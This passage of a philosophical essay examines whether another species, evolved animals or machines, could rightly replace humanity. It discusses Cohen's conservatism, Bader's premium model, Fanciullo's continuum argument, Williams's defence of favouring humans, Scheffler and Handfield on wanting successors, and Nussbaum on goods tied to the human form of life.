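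The comparison also suggests a reply for Frick. A forester who wants a wood to last has reason to plant trees, but only until the wood is healthy, because the reason comes from her concern for the wood. She need not want as many trees as the soil will hold. Frick can likewise say that there is reason to have enough children to keep humanity going but, so far as humanity's final value is concerned, no reason to have as many as possible. Finneron-Burns asks how many people it takes to make up humanity. There is no exact answer, but foresters can look after a wood without knowing exactly how many trees it takes to make one.

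The question of replacement depends more on what makes a wood the same wood. A wood survives if its old trees seed the young ones before dying out, but if a fire clears the ground and different trees grow from seed blown in from elsewhere, the result is a new wood on the old site. Frick's reason could therefore apply to distant descendants who learned from their parents, generation after generation, even if they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*. It would not apply to animals that evolved separately. Machines trained on human records are harder to place, rather like saplings grown from the wood's own seed in a distant nursery.

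### How much extra weight an existing thing gets

Cohen's bias has limits, and a large enough improvement can justify replacing something. Bader expresses this as a formula. Let *x* be the value of an existing thing, leaving aside the fact that it exists, and let *y* be the value of the thing that would replace it. Let Δ(*x*) be the extra weight that the existing thing gets for being the particular valuable thing it is, which we can call its *premium*. The conservative allows the replacement only if

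*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future in which humanity continues is worth 100, counting everything that makes a future good, and that existing things carry a premium of 10. The successors' future might be worth 100, 105 or 120. A stricter conservative might hold that no improvement could justify the exchange.

| Worth of the successors' future | Substitution view | Conservative view with a premium of 10 | Strict conservative view |
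|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Either future will do | Keep humanity, 110 to 100 | Keep humanity |
| 105 | Prefer the successors | Keep humanity, 110 to 105 | Keep humanity |
| 120 | Prefer the successors | Prefer the successors, 120 to 110 | Keep humanity |

The table covers only which future to prefer, not what anyone may do to bring it about. In the middle row, the conservative gives up 5 units of value to keep humanity. Cohen acknowledges this sacrifice and calls conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up some value to keep valuable things.

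The result in the middle row depends entirely on the size of the premium. If it were 4, the conservative would prefer the successors there, and if it were 25, the conservative would keep humanity in every row. Bader finds nothing in Cohen that fixes the premium, and asks whether and how it depends on a thing's value. If it rises more steeply than value, we should save a few great symphonies before a large number of lullabies, even if the lullabies are worth more in total. If it rises less steeply, or is the same for everything, we should sometimes save the lullabies first, even if the symphonies are worth more.

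If the premium is a fixed amount, the result also depends on how we count. Suppose the premium is always 10. If human culture is one thing worth 100, the total is 110. If it is a thousand traditions worth 0.1 each, and each gets its own premium, the total is 10,100, far more than any successor in the table. It would be absurd for humanity's claim to survive to depend on whether we count the blues and gospel as one tradition or two. A premium of one tenth of each thing's value avoids this, because the total is 110 however we count. That is a reason to prefer a proportional premium, though it doesn't explain why the proportion should be a tenth.

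Bader also asks about existing things that are bad, and human culture includes some, such as blood feuds. If good things gain value by existing, perhaps bad things get a penalty for existing. Suppose an existing custom is worth −10 and the penalty is 3, so that it counts as −13. A new custom worth −12 would then seem an improvement. Once people had adopted it, it would count as −15, and a custom worth −14 would seem an improvement in turn. A society could go from bad to much worse through steps that each looked like progress. The obvious way to avoid this is to give bad things no penalty, but then Cohen needs to explain why existence matters for good things and not for bad ones.

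### Fanciullo's continuum

The difficulty of fixing the premium resembles an objection that Fanciullo makes to Frick and others, whose theories he calls *additional value views*. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, for example, appeal to past people who made sacrifices for later generations, and argue that we would wrong them by letting those sacrifices come to nothing. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would leave important human business undone. Fanciullo's argument is about extinction with nobody to follow, and it begins with four outcomes:

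- **A:** People go on being born indefinitely, and all their lives are miserable.
- **B:** Humanity dies out because no more people come into existence, while the last generation lives out its natural span.
- **C:** People go on being born indefinitely, and all their lives are barely *not* worth living.
- **D:** People go on being born indefinitely, and all their lives are barely worth living.

Fanciullo thinks extinction is clearly better than A, and he expects defenders of additional value to agree. He expects them to prefer extinction to C also, since they want humanity to flourish, not merely exist. But D is better than extinction, because the lives in it are good, though only barely, and humanity survives.

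He then turns D into C by changing one life at a time from barely worth living to barely not worth living. Someone who counts only welfare can say that survival stops being better than extinction when the good lives no longer outweigh the bad. Defenders of additional value must say whether survival is still better just past this point, when bad lives outnumber good ones by the smallest possible margin.

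If they say no, Fanciullo replies, humanity's value almost never matters. Welfare alone already favours survival when the balance is positive, so humanity's value is decisive only when good and bad cancel exactly. If they say yes, they have to say which later change makes survival no longer better than extinction. Suppose there are a thousand lives instead of an unlimited number, each worth either +1 or −1, and humanity's own value is 100. With 500 lives of each sort, total welfare is zero. Each further change turns a good life into a bad one and lowers the total by 2. After fifty changes, total welfare is −100, which exactly cancels humanity's value, and the fifty-first makes extinction better. If humanity's value were 120, the sixty-first change would do so instead, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose the number.

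He also doesn't think it helps to say that the two outcomes are too different to compare exactly. In an example he takes from Parfit, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, since one more good paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Survival and extinction might be only roughly comparable in the same way. But C is supposed to be definitely worse than extinction, so the comparison must become definite somewhere on the way to C, and that point needs explaining too.

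Fanciullo admits that none of this refutes additional value views, because there could be a correct cut-off that nobody knows how to find. The objection also seems to apply to anyone who cares about more than one thing. Most people would let a minor painting burn to save a stranger from a broken leg, and would accept a bruise to save the *Mona Lisa*. They can't say exactly where their answer changes between these cases, but few would conclude that they should care only about preventing injury.

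If successors take humanity's place, some of the additional values no longer favour humanity, because the successors supply them too. For instance, if the value lies in there being creatures who value things, a future inhabited by successors also has it. The values that still favour humanity are those particular to it, such as its final value (its value for its own sake) on a conservative reading, which favours keeping the particular valuable thing that already exists, or perhaps a debt to past people who made sacrifices for the future of their own species.

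Fanciullo's objection that humanity's value would make almost no difference also fails when the choice is between humanity and its successors. It relied on the fact that welfare alone usually settles the choice between survival and extinction. If a human future were worth 100 in welfare and a successors' future 105, welfare would slightly favour the successors, but a premium of 10 on humanity would reverse the choice. The premium would do so whenever the successors' future was worth between 100 and 110.

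The complaint about arbitrariness, however, still applies in full. If we improve the successors' lives one by one, the conservative must eventually agree that their future is preferable, but can't explain why that happens at 110 and not at 108. Someone who counts only welfare can explain it, but must also accept that if the two futures contained exactly equal welfare, making one successor's life very slightly happier would make it better for every human tradition and friendship to end. Some people will find this harder to believe than a threshold that nobody can explain.

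In the later *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo is more sympathetic to his opponents. He distinguishes *outright value views* from *conditional value views*, and argues that the recent attacks are problems for outright views but that many conditional views avoid them entirely. On a conditional view, humanity's value might count for a great deal if people's lives are worth living and for nothing if they aren't. He thinks conditional views have their own drawbacks and still face a challenge. These views alone also don't settle whether another species could replace humanity. If human lives and the successors' lives would both be good, both meet the condition, and a defender still has to say whether the value belongs to humanity or to any species whose members live well.

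### The successors' culture would be irreplaceable too

Once the successors sing, their songs are existing valuable things too. The songs have composers, first performances, and pupils who learned them from teachers, so Grau's reason for treating *Winterreise* as irreplaceable applies equally to these songs.

Suppose the successors later find human DNA in a sealed vault and learn how to bring humanity back, but the planet can't support both species. Using the earlier numbers, let a restored human future be worth 100 and theirs 95. On the conservative view, they should not bring humanity back, because the gain would be only 5 and the view requires more than 10. For the same reason, the view also implies that humans should have refused to make way for successors whose future was worth 105. The conservative view therefore favours whichever species already exists, and humans benefit from it only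 because they happen to be here.

Bader thinks this symmetry threatens the whole idea of a premium. If the successors' culture would gain a 10-unit premium by coming into existence, we should apparently count those units before deciding. The comparison in the middle row then becomes 115 to 110 in the successors' favour, and the conservative gives the same answer as someone who believes in substitution. Cohen could reply that a premium doesn't count in advance if it depends on our choosing to create the thing. But the premium would exist afterwards, so people would have to dread the replacement beforehand and be glad of it, or at least not mind, once it had happened.

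Bader calls this a dynamic inconsistency in attitudes. It doesn't seem to be a decisive objection, because people often live with a similar inconsistency. A couple can have good reasons not to have a third child, have one anyway, and rightly be glad that she exists. In a replacement, nobody even needs to change their attitude, because humans are the ones who dread it and members of the other species are the ones who are glad of it.

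He adds another case. Suppose again that humanity's future is worth 100, and that a species worth 105 or another worth 112 could replace it. With a premium of 10, only the species worth 112 justifies replacement. But suppose people bring about the one worth 105 anyway. That species now has a premium too, and since 112 is only 7 more than 105, it should stay. Choosing it was a mistake, but one that no longer needs correcting. This sounds paradoxical, but it may be how we should think about history. Many existing cultures began in conquests that nobody should have carried out, and that is no reason to abolish them.

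On Bader's reading of Cohen, the bias covers everything whose existence doesn't depend on the choice at hand, including future things. If a successor species were certain to replace humanity whatever anyone did, the bias would favor both species, and if it favored them equally, there would be no loss of particular value to regret. This is hard to believe, since we can't prevent our friends from dying and don't regret their deaths any less for that.

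Bader traces these problems to trying to express irreplaceability as a quantity of extra value. Cohen wanted to say that valuable things themselves matter, and not just the value in them. A premium only adds to that value, so a successor with enough value can still replace them. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect, or that their value can't be separated from them. Either approach would make sense of someone who thinks that successors worth 120 would have a better world than ours and still mourns what had gone.

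Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three ways of justifying the conservative intuition. *Existential conservatism* appeals to the fact that a thing exists, *attitudinal conservatism* to the fact that someone values it, and *object-affecting conservatism* to how our actions affect the thing itself. Nebel argues that the object-affecting version can solve problems that the other two face. It might help with Bader's symmetry, because ending a tradition affects that tradition, whereas declining to start one affects none. The successors' culture would then have a claim on us only once it existed. The weak point is the assumption that things can go better or worse for a tradition. It is harder to say what a song loses when people stop singing it than what a singer loses by dying.

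*Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether Neanderthals sang, but if they did, a conservative should say that the world lost something that no later music has replaced. A conservative should also say that *Winterreise* is now as irreplaceable as any Neanderthal song was, and that nobody should give it up to have Neanderthal singing back.

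## The view that humans rightly judge and care from a human standpoint

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the moral philosopher Bernard Williams argues that for human beings, someone's being human is already a reason to give them special consideration. He uses a case like that of firefighters who go into a burning building without first asking how clever or musical the people inside are. If he is right, humans may prefer a future with humans in it to an equally good one in which another sentient species has replaced them, and they don't owe that species an argument it would accept.

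Williams's reason holds only for humans, unlike the conservative's reason to keep Chartres. It is closer to Cohen's personal valuing, but Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, point out that Cohen's reason depends on a person's relationship to the thing valued, while Williams seems to treat "it's a human being" as a reason that doesn't depend on any other.

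### No cosmic point of view

Renaissance writers who followed Petrarch celebrated the excellence of human beings, while Luther thought human beings were hideously fallen. Williams notices that both sides assumed humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things. People who feel crushed by the size of the universe assume this too, but they think the importance is close to zero. Williams suspects Bertrand Russell of thinking this way, and prefers the attitude of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

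Williams thinks the crushing sense that human activities are insignificant comes from a confusion. There is no cosmic standard for them to fall short of. They can matter or fail to matter only from a point of view that somebody has, and so far the only one available is ours.

This view counts against two opposite responses to replacement. Someone who doesn't mind replacement because, from the point of view of the universe, it makes no difference who makes music is relying on a viewpoint that nobody occupies. Williams would say the same of someone who claims that it is simply better for the world to contain reason and culture, no matter whose. He agrees that humans value these capacities, but denies that they matter from the point of view of the universe. If they count because humans care about them, he argues, being human can also count, because humans care about that too.

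Peter Singer, the best-known critic of favouring one's own species, doesn't believe that the universe favours humans either. Utilitarians like him often correct for bias by imagining an ideal observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and gives each creature's suffering equal weight. Williams argues that being this observer for even a few seconds would be unbearable, because it would mean taking on every creature's pain at once, and that anyone who acted on the experience would destroy the planet if they could.

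Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that the observer would also take on the world's happiness, and would want to end the world only if it contained too little happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, doubts that pleasure would console a mind in such torment. He compares the case to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says no. Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different from destroying an existing one. Singer and Savulescu's reply seems enough to show that the observer need not want to end the world. But the observer is still not much help with the question of replacement, because an observer who registers only happiness and suffering can't tell us whether anything else has been lost.

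### Whether favouring humans is a prejudice

*All Animals Are Equal* (Singer 1989) approaches the treatment of animals through the Black liberation and women's movements. Singer opposes *speciesism*, which he defines as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others (quoted in Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*). If someone's being white is a bad reason to help them, it is fair to ask why their being human should be a good one.

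Williams replies that few racists or sexists ever cited race or sex alone as their reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character that helped keep them in charge. People who give "it's a human being" as a reason do so openly and usually add nothing, and it's hard to see what they could add. Only humans have literature, for example, but that doesn't explain why it should be acceptable to eat a pig and not a person who can't read.

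Savulescu thinks this difference is accidental, since a racist could simply cite race, and some people defend the special treatment of humans by saying that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams is describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admits the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is free of prejudice. Grau reads Williams correctly, but the admission leaves Singer's charge unanswered, since a racist who gives no reasons is no better than one who gives bad reasons. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends the more modest claim that people can favour their own species without being prejudiced. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the same claim with a different argument, because many philosophers have found Kagan's unsatisfactory. Even if this claim is true, people who favour humans without prejudice may still be mistaken.

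Williams also points out that oppressed people can speak for themselves. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. With other animals that is the only possible question, because they can't ask for a justification or understand one. Whatever this difference shows about pigs, it doesn't help justify favoring humans over the animals in the opening case. Those animals stop work over an injustice, so they could certainly ask why human music should get special treatment, and "because it's human" might sound to them much as "because he's white" sounds to us.

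Savulescu's other main charge is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, is a matter of chromosomes or of who can interbreed with whom, and neither has any moral significance. He imagines discovering that half of all human beings are made of silicon instead of carbon, and thinks we wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees, but argues that when we think morally, we use an everyday idea of the kind of creature a human being is. That idea is much older than genetics, and it would include both the silicon people and the old friend whose DNA test puts him in another species. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau credits her with the same point about biology.

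To show that this everyday idea shapes how we act, Grau cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or feel, so its mental capacities can't explain why we refuse. Jeff McMahan, who believes that we should judge each creature by its own characteristics, concedes that his approach has trouble justifying such practices. But he asks whether that is a reason to doubt the theory or the practices. Grau sees a clash between two sensibilities and doubts that argument will ever reconcile them.

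The everyday idea of what is human answers the charge that the boundary is arbitrary, but only by making the boundary easier to move. If silicon neighbours are human because they have always lived among us, then uploaded friends might be human too, and perhaps so might a species that had lived alongside us for a thousand years.

### Superior visitors

Williams accepts that things would be different if other creatures could answer back, and he ends his essay by imagining some. He thinks that if visitors from space tried to eat us, we should defend ourselves, and that it would be crazy to debate their rights. Friendly visitors are a harder case. Some might be kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces full of what look like worms, and might want to live quite close to us. Others might be good-looking, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. These visitors have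 learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

Humans would probably divide into resisters and collaborators. The resisters would call on people to stand up for humanity, much as a national minority might defend its culture against a larger neighbour. They would appeal to loyalty to one's species, which Williams says is an ethical idea we already have. We seldom put it into words because no other creature on Earth could make the same appeal for its own species.

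The collaborators can try to persuade their fellow humans with arguments that aren't peculiar to humans, just as someone who wants the Basques to assimilate needn't argue from Basque culture. If they appeal to principles that any rational creature would accept, those principles might require only that the two species keep their distance. But if the species have to live together, shared principles aren't guaranteed to protect what is peculiar to humans. Williams then imagines that the visitors, who are fair-minded and know human history, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator might hesitate to agree, but he couldn't be sure that his hesitation wasn't, by his own standards, another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

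Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever decide to remove humanity, but he would accept the decision if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says that self-interest might make it rational to resist even when morality required people to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether believers in universal principles could justify resistance on moral grounds. Savulescu also seems to follow McMahan in allowing a little partiality towards humans because of our special relations with them. Yet he concludes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, a view close to Shiller's.

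"Which Side Are You On?" is also the title of a song Florence Reece wrote in 1931 for striking coal miners in Harlan County, Kentucky. The miners thought they were in the right, and anyone who joined them could say why. They weren't asking people to back miners whatever they did. This kind of solidarity fits Singer's answer better than Williams's. But it would be odd for a striker to change sides as soon as a fair-minded arbitrator found slightly in the company's favour. Loyalty seems to count for something when the arguments are close, but for much less when one side is plainly wrong.

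Williams's visitors are also a threat, whereas in the opening case people freely stop having children and the successors appear millions of years later, so there is nobody to resist. Loyalty to the species would then have to give people a reason to have children, which is a much stronger claim than that it gives them a reason to fight back.

### Music that no human could enjoy

Savulescu believes he and Williams disagree about what reasons are. He thinks we have a reason to relieve someone's pain because pain is bad, whether or not we care about it. Williams thinks a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach it by deliberating soundly from motives they already have. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care, and anything goes. Grau replies that Williams's "motives" include loyalties, emotional habits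 and long-term projects, and that imagination can change them, so an indifferent father may well be able to reason his way to caring. More importantly here, Grau adds that even if some reasons hold whatever anyone wants, a reason to care about human beings could be one of them.

The theory of reasons therefore doesn't settle whether humans may favour humanity or what makes music good. Suppose the successors make their music out of weak electric fields, which they feel along their sides as some fish do. A human could study the patterns on a screen for years but could never enjoy them. The theory leaves open whether this music would be good.

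An *objectivist* about value thinks that whether the successors' electric music is good depends on the music and on what it does for those who can feel it, and that human opinion has no authority. On this view, the music could be better than anything by Bach. Williams might suspect objectivists of reviving the idea of a cosmic order that gives things their value, but Savulescu denies that his view needs one. He claims only that some things, such as suffering, really are bad. Objectivists have to explain how humans could know that the electric music was good. Humans would probably have to rely on the successors' testimony, as a deaf person relies on friends who can hear.

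Other philosophers tie value to human responses. In a 1989 paper, David Lewis proposed that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. David Wiggins compares values with colours. A tomato is red because of how it looks to people with normal sight, but it wouldn't stop being red if everyone went colour-blind. Similarly, if a theory ties value to the responses humans actually have, *Winterreise* can remain good after the last human has died.

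Humans cannot sense the electric music, but they can respond to other things about it. Somebody who understood how the successors practised for years, and how a fine performance silenced a crowd, might well be glad that such music existed. A theory based on human responses can therefore count the music as good rather than worthless. It is less able to rank one electric piece above another, because Lewis's test requires us to imagine the music fully, and people without the electric sense may be unable to do so.

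On a *judge-relative* theory, the responses that count are those of whoever is judging. A successor who calls the music beautiful and a human who says it isn't are both right, just as two people can disagree about liquorice without either being wrong. Lewis's own theory is close to this. By "we" he meant the speaker and others with similar dispositions, so a successor who used his definition would be talking about successors.

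| What makes music good | Electric music that no human can enjoy | Human music when only the successors are left |
|---|---|---|
| Features that don't depend on the judge's opinion | It may be better than Bach. | It is still good, even if it bores the successors. |
| The responses humans actually have | It is good if humans who understood it would be glad it existed. | It is still good, because human responses settle the matter. |
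| The responses of whoever is judging | It may be good when a successor judges and not when a human does. | Humans now can truly call it good, and the successors can truly deny it. |

On the view in the last row, humans could truly say that the world had lost its best music while their successors truly said that it had gained its best music, with no further fact to argue about. That conclusion seems premature, because if the two species ever met, each could teach the other what to attend to, much as people learn to love music from a distant country, and someone who changed their mind would think they had discovered something.

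None of the three theories makes good music exclusively human, and Williams doesn't say that it is. He thinks all our judging starts from a human standpoint, but that is a claim about who is judging, and people can judge from that standpoint that whales or strangers matter. He mentions that the word "humane" covers kindness to animals.

### Wanting somebody to come after us

Someone who thinks the electric music is superb may still want human beings to continue. Scheffler argues in *The Afterlife* that we depend on later generations more than we realise. He asks us to imagine living out our normal lives but knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children any more, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. He conjectures that in either case many people would lose heart.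 Working on a cure for cancer that needs fifty years of research would seem pointless, and even art and music might mean less to people. Scheffler calls the survival of other people after our own deaths an "afterlife", and thinks that in some ways it matters to us more than our own survival.

Trisel (2004), however, argues in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts* that people greatly exaggerate when they say life would be pointless without future generations, and that by reasonable standards of significance, our efforts can be worthwhile however long humanity lasts. Trisel seems right about supper with friends, which people don't eat for the sake of future generations. Scheffler's case is stronger for projects that one generation begins and another has to finish.

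For a cancer researcher, a successor species could replace future humans only if it got the same cancers. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler distinguishes four kinds of reason for wanting people to come after us: our interest in the success of our own activities, our love of humanity, our wish to preserve what we value, and a form of reciprocity, since future people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for much of the meaning in our lives. Strangers who evolve millions of years later can't finish our research, aren't the humanity we love, and have never heard of the things we value. They owe their existence to us only in the sense that our disappearance made room for them.

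Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, also thinks our wish for successors is personal. Handfield reports in *A good exit* that Lenman compares us with a couple who had planned on children and learn that they can't have any. Their disappointment makes sense, but it doesn't show that the world needed another child. Lenman sees no obvious importance, from an impersonal standpoint, in when humanity ends, since some generation will have to be the last. He also rejects the idea that humanity would be dying young. A species has no natural lifespan, so it can't miss adulthood as a person who dies at ten does, and its "childhood" is just whatever turns out to have come early. On the view in *Unfinished Business*, by contrast, timing does matter, since a later end might leave less undone.

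Handfield agrees that the strongest reasons to put off extinction are reasons of partiality, and that they apply most strongly to the generations near the end. He adds an asymmetry to Lenman's argument. Putting off extinction spares the people who would have been last, and it doesn't make those who become the last generation instead worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed. This seems to give every generation a reason to leave the problem to the next.

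His model of a generation's well-being has two parts:

*w* = *p* + *s*.

Handfield distinguishes private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, from shared goods, which it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. In a note, he says that if unrelated aliens happened to achieve what we had hoped our descendants would, it would add nothing to our well-being. He thinks that cultural continuity matters here, not biological species. He suggests that a more sophisticated model could weight the shared goods by how closely the generations are connected.

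That version can be applied to replacement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the last human generation has private goods worth 60 and descendants who carried on all its projects would add 20. Machines trained on human records would add 10 if they count as half connected, and animals that evolved separately would add nothing.

| Who comes next | Private goods | Shared goods | Well-being of the last human generation |
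|---|---|---|---|
| Human descendants who carry on its projects | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Machines brought up on human records | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Animals that evolved separately | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The table covers only what the last humans gain or lose, so it leaves out the successors' own happiness. The animals in the bottom row could have better lives than anyone in history. The value of the shared goods to the last humans can also be negative, as in Handfield's examples of descendants who commit terrible injustices, or who destroy great works of art and make kitsch instead. The last generation would be better off if its successors were strangers who had never heard of *Winterreise* than if they were great-grandchildren who burned the score.

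Handfield expects partial and impartial reasons to conflict eventually. Even if people leave Earth before the Sun engulfs it in about five billion years, the universe will eventually become too cold to live in. If humanity lasts long enough, there will be a time when all future lives are certain to be wretched. The people alive then will still want someone to carry on their projects, though it would be better if no one did. He warns that they may find this hard to see. Humans judging whether a happier species should succeed them might have the same difficulty.

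### Kinship and human bodies

Finneron-Burns challenges people who find a world of conscious machines troubling to say why human bodies matter. Drawing on Williams, she answers that it wouldn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots had culture, but it might matter to us because of the kinship we feel with our own kind. She therefore includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, alongside reason, culture and flourishing. Williams himself thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so he wouldn't say that humans and robots matter equally from it.

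By this definition, humanity would have ended if uploads or machines replaced us, however well they lived. It would also have ended in the Stupid Virus case, or if one man and one woman survived a catastrophe and couldn't rebuild the population, or if every human being led a wretched life.

Kinship doesn't support all of this. If everyone alive were miserable under a worldwide tyranny, they would still be our kin, and their misery would make most of us more anxious to help them. People who lose the power of reason also remain our kin. If kinship is what matters, then reason, culture and flourishing seem to be things we want for human beings rather than conditions for belonging to humanity.

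This view doesn't clearly support requiring a human body either. Savulescu's silicon neighbours would still be our neighbours. If a woman's daughter were uploaded, and the upload remembered their quarrels and still rang on Sundays, the mother would be cold to feel no kinship with it just because the body was gone. She might doubt that the upload was her daughter, or that it was conscious, but those are different worries. And if Handfield is right that cultural continuity is what lets later generations benefit us, a machine that kept up our songs could do more for us than a human descendant who despised them.

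People can also feel kinship that gives them no good reason to favour anyone. Pugh and colleagues imagine that someone has time to save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or one person on the other. He may perhaps save the one if it is his brother, but not merely because they belong to the same race. So a feeling of kinship can justify favouring someone only if the attachment is valuable in some way. Attachment to humanity may be valuable, because it has moved people to send food to strangers and shelter refugees. But Pugh and colleagues conclude that partiality for humanity, even if it is defensible, could at most limit how far people should enhance themselves. It would be surprising if it could justify much more against another species.

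Kinship with other humans does not justify Finneron-Burns's claim that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans simply to die out. Suppose the last human learns that, long after her death, other animals will sing and grieve for their friends. Her kinship with humans gives her a reason to wish that the singers were human, but no reason to be indifferent between their singing and silence. From her human standpoint, she may well be glad that they will sing.

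A father may cross the country to hear his daughter play the violin even though a better violinist lives next door. He has a good reason to go, but he would be absurd to conclude that the neighbour wasn't playing music.

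## The view that the goods depend on how human beings live

In the *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal and ageless if he stays on her island. He admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful and will grow old, but he goes home to her. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum opens her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990) with this choice, and thinks most readers want him to go. People admire Odysseus for his courage, resourcefulness and loyal love, and he would seem to have little use for courage or resourcefulness if nothing could hurt him.

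Her argument suggests a principled reason why another species might be unable to take over human goods. Perhaps friendship and solidarity can exist only within a form of life like ours. A *form of life* is the set of bodily, social and practical conditions under which a kind of creature lives, including its needs, its lifespan and its dependence on others. Williams gives humans a reason to side with humans even if the successors have everything we have. But if these goods need a human form of life, the successors lack them, and even an impartial judge should recognize that.

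### What the Greek gods lack

Aristotle held that only human beings have concepts such as just and unjust, because beasts can't form them and gods have no use for them. *Non-Relative Virtues* (Nussbaum, 1987) explains why through the way such words get their meaning. People used "thunder" to name a noise they heard in the clouds, so those who disagreed about whether Zeus made it were still arguing about the same noise. Similarly, everyone has to deal with the fear of death, bodily appetites and limited resources. "Courage", "moderation" and "justice" name dealing with these things well, whatever that turns out to involve. The words would have nothing to name in the life of a god who never faced these problems.

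Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, quotes Nussbaum's fuller version of the argument. Courage is a way of acting in the face of death. Moderation is a way of managing appetite in a creature that too much food or drink can make ill and eventually kill. Justice and generosity deal with things like food, which people need to live. If children didn't need parents to survive, and citizens didn't need a city, human relationships would take on the "optional, playful character" that Homer gives the gods. In a passage from her earlier book *The Fragility of Goodness*, quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, she similarly finds a beauty in being willing to love someone even though love is unstable, and thinks a completely trustworthy love would lack it.

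This is persuasive about solidarity. The Gdańsk strikers could lose their wages, but an employer couldn't use that threat against a god who never needs to eat. It is less persuasive about music. Nussbaum mentions that Aristotle recognises no virtue of moderation in listening to attractive sounds, because people don't find this a problem. Homer's gods also have music, though presumably no laments for one another. At the end of the first book of the *Iliad*, they feast while Apollo plays the lyre and the Muses sing.

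Bierson, in *And All Shall Be Changed*, thinks Nussbaum goes too far even about courage. A person who never meets danger can still be brave if they would do the right thing when facing it, and a god could be brave in the same way. But Bierson admits that it wouldn't matter much to a god that he would have been a coward as a mortal, just as it doesn't matter much to an accountant that he would be hopeless at hunting with a spear.

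Bierson asks whether the virtues would still be worth having in the Christian new creation, where nobody dies. Some skills, such as firefighting, are valuable only because things go wrong, and the virtues might be like that. Bierson answers that people need virtues to enjoy things when they go right. For example, only a just person can fully enjoy living among equals. Friendship also seems worth having when things go right. Friends help each other move house and visit each other in hospital, but mostly they like each other's company, and they could go on liking it if nobody ever needed help again. The value of solidarity depends much more on things going wrong, as the value of firefighting does.

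### Whether valuing requires death

Scheffler makes the broader claim, in 3:16 AM's interview *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, that our values and relationships are shaped by the fact that we will die and by our knowledge of it. He says that we live under "extreme temporal scarcity" and that there is no reason to think immortal beings would value the same things. Someone with forty summers left has to choose between learning the cello and learning Greek, and the choice shows what they care about, but an immortal could do both. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this claim with John Rawls's view that questions of justice arise only when goods are moderately scarce. Nobody would need rules for sharing unlimited goods, and people with unlimited time might similarly have no need to decide what was worth doing.

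The idea draws partly on Williams's essay on *The Makropulos Case*, a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whom an elixir has kept at the age of forty-two for three hundred years. Nothing interests her any more, and she finally refuses another dose and dies. Scheffler has some sympathy with Williams's conclusion that death gives life its meaning, and in *Fear, Death, and Confidence* he argues that our deaths are necessary for us to stay confident that our activities are worth doing.

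Fischer wrote before Scheffler and was answering Nussbaum, but his reply applies to both. People can show courage in the face of pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love. Children who couldn't die could still suffer terribly if nobody looked after them. A failed marriage might even be worse for immortals, because the unhappiness could go on for ever. Fischer also gives the lighter example of a philosopher who wants to publish in a leading journal. She has unlimited time to submit papers, but the journal can reject any number of them, and colleagues may ask why someone so old has published so little.

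Greek literature itself supports Fischer. In *Prometheus Bound*, traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, Zeus has Prometheus chained to a rock for giving fire to human beings. Prometheus is immortal, and so are the daughters of Oceanus, who come to keep him company. When Hermes warns them to leave before Zeus strikes, they refuse because they hate traitors. They risk sharing his punishment and gain nothing by staying, which looks like solidarity. So solidarity seems to need creatures that others can hurt, but those creatures don't have to be mortal.

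Much also depends on what "immortal" means, and IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, complains that people who argue about life extension often mean different things by it. If members of a species never aged but could still drown, one who jumped into a river to save a stranger would be risking thousands of years of life, compared with a few decades for a human. Such a creature would still have plenty of chances to be brave, although it might take fewer of them.

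Scheffler seems right that a very different lifespan would change what creatures value. An intelligent mayfly with one day to live couldn't have a friendship of thirty years. But the effect of lifespan is a matter of degree, and the human lifespan also rules things out, such as whatever two friends might come to mean to each other after six hundred years. Nussbaum remarks that every form of life has its limits, including the imagined life of a god, which excludes whatever is beautiful in struggling against limits.

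### Hume on scarcity

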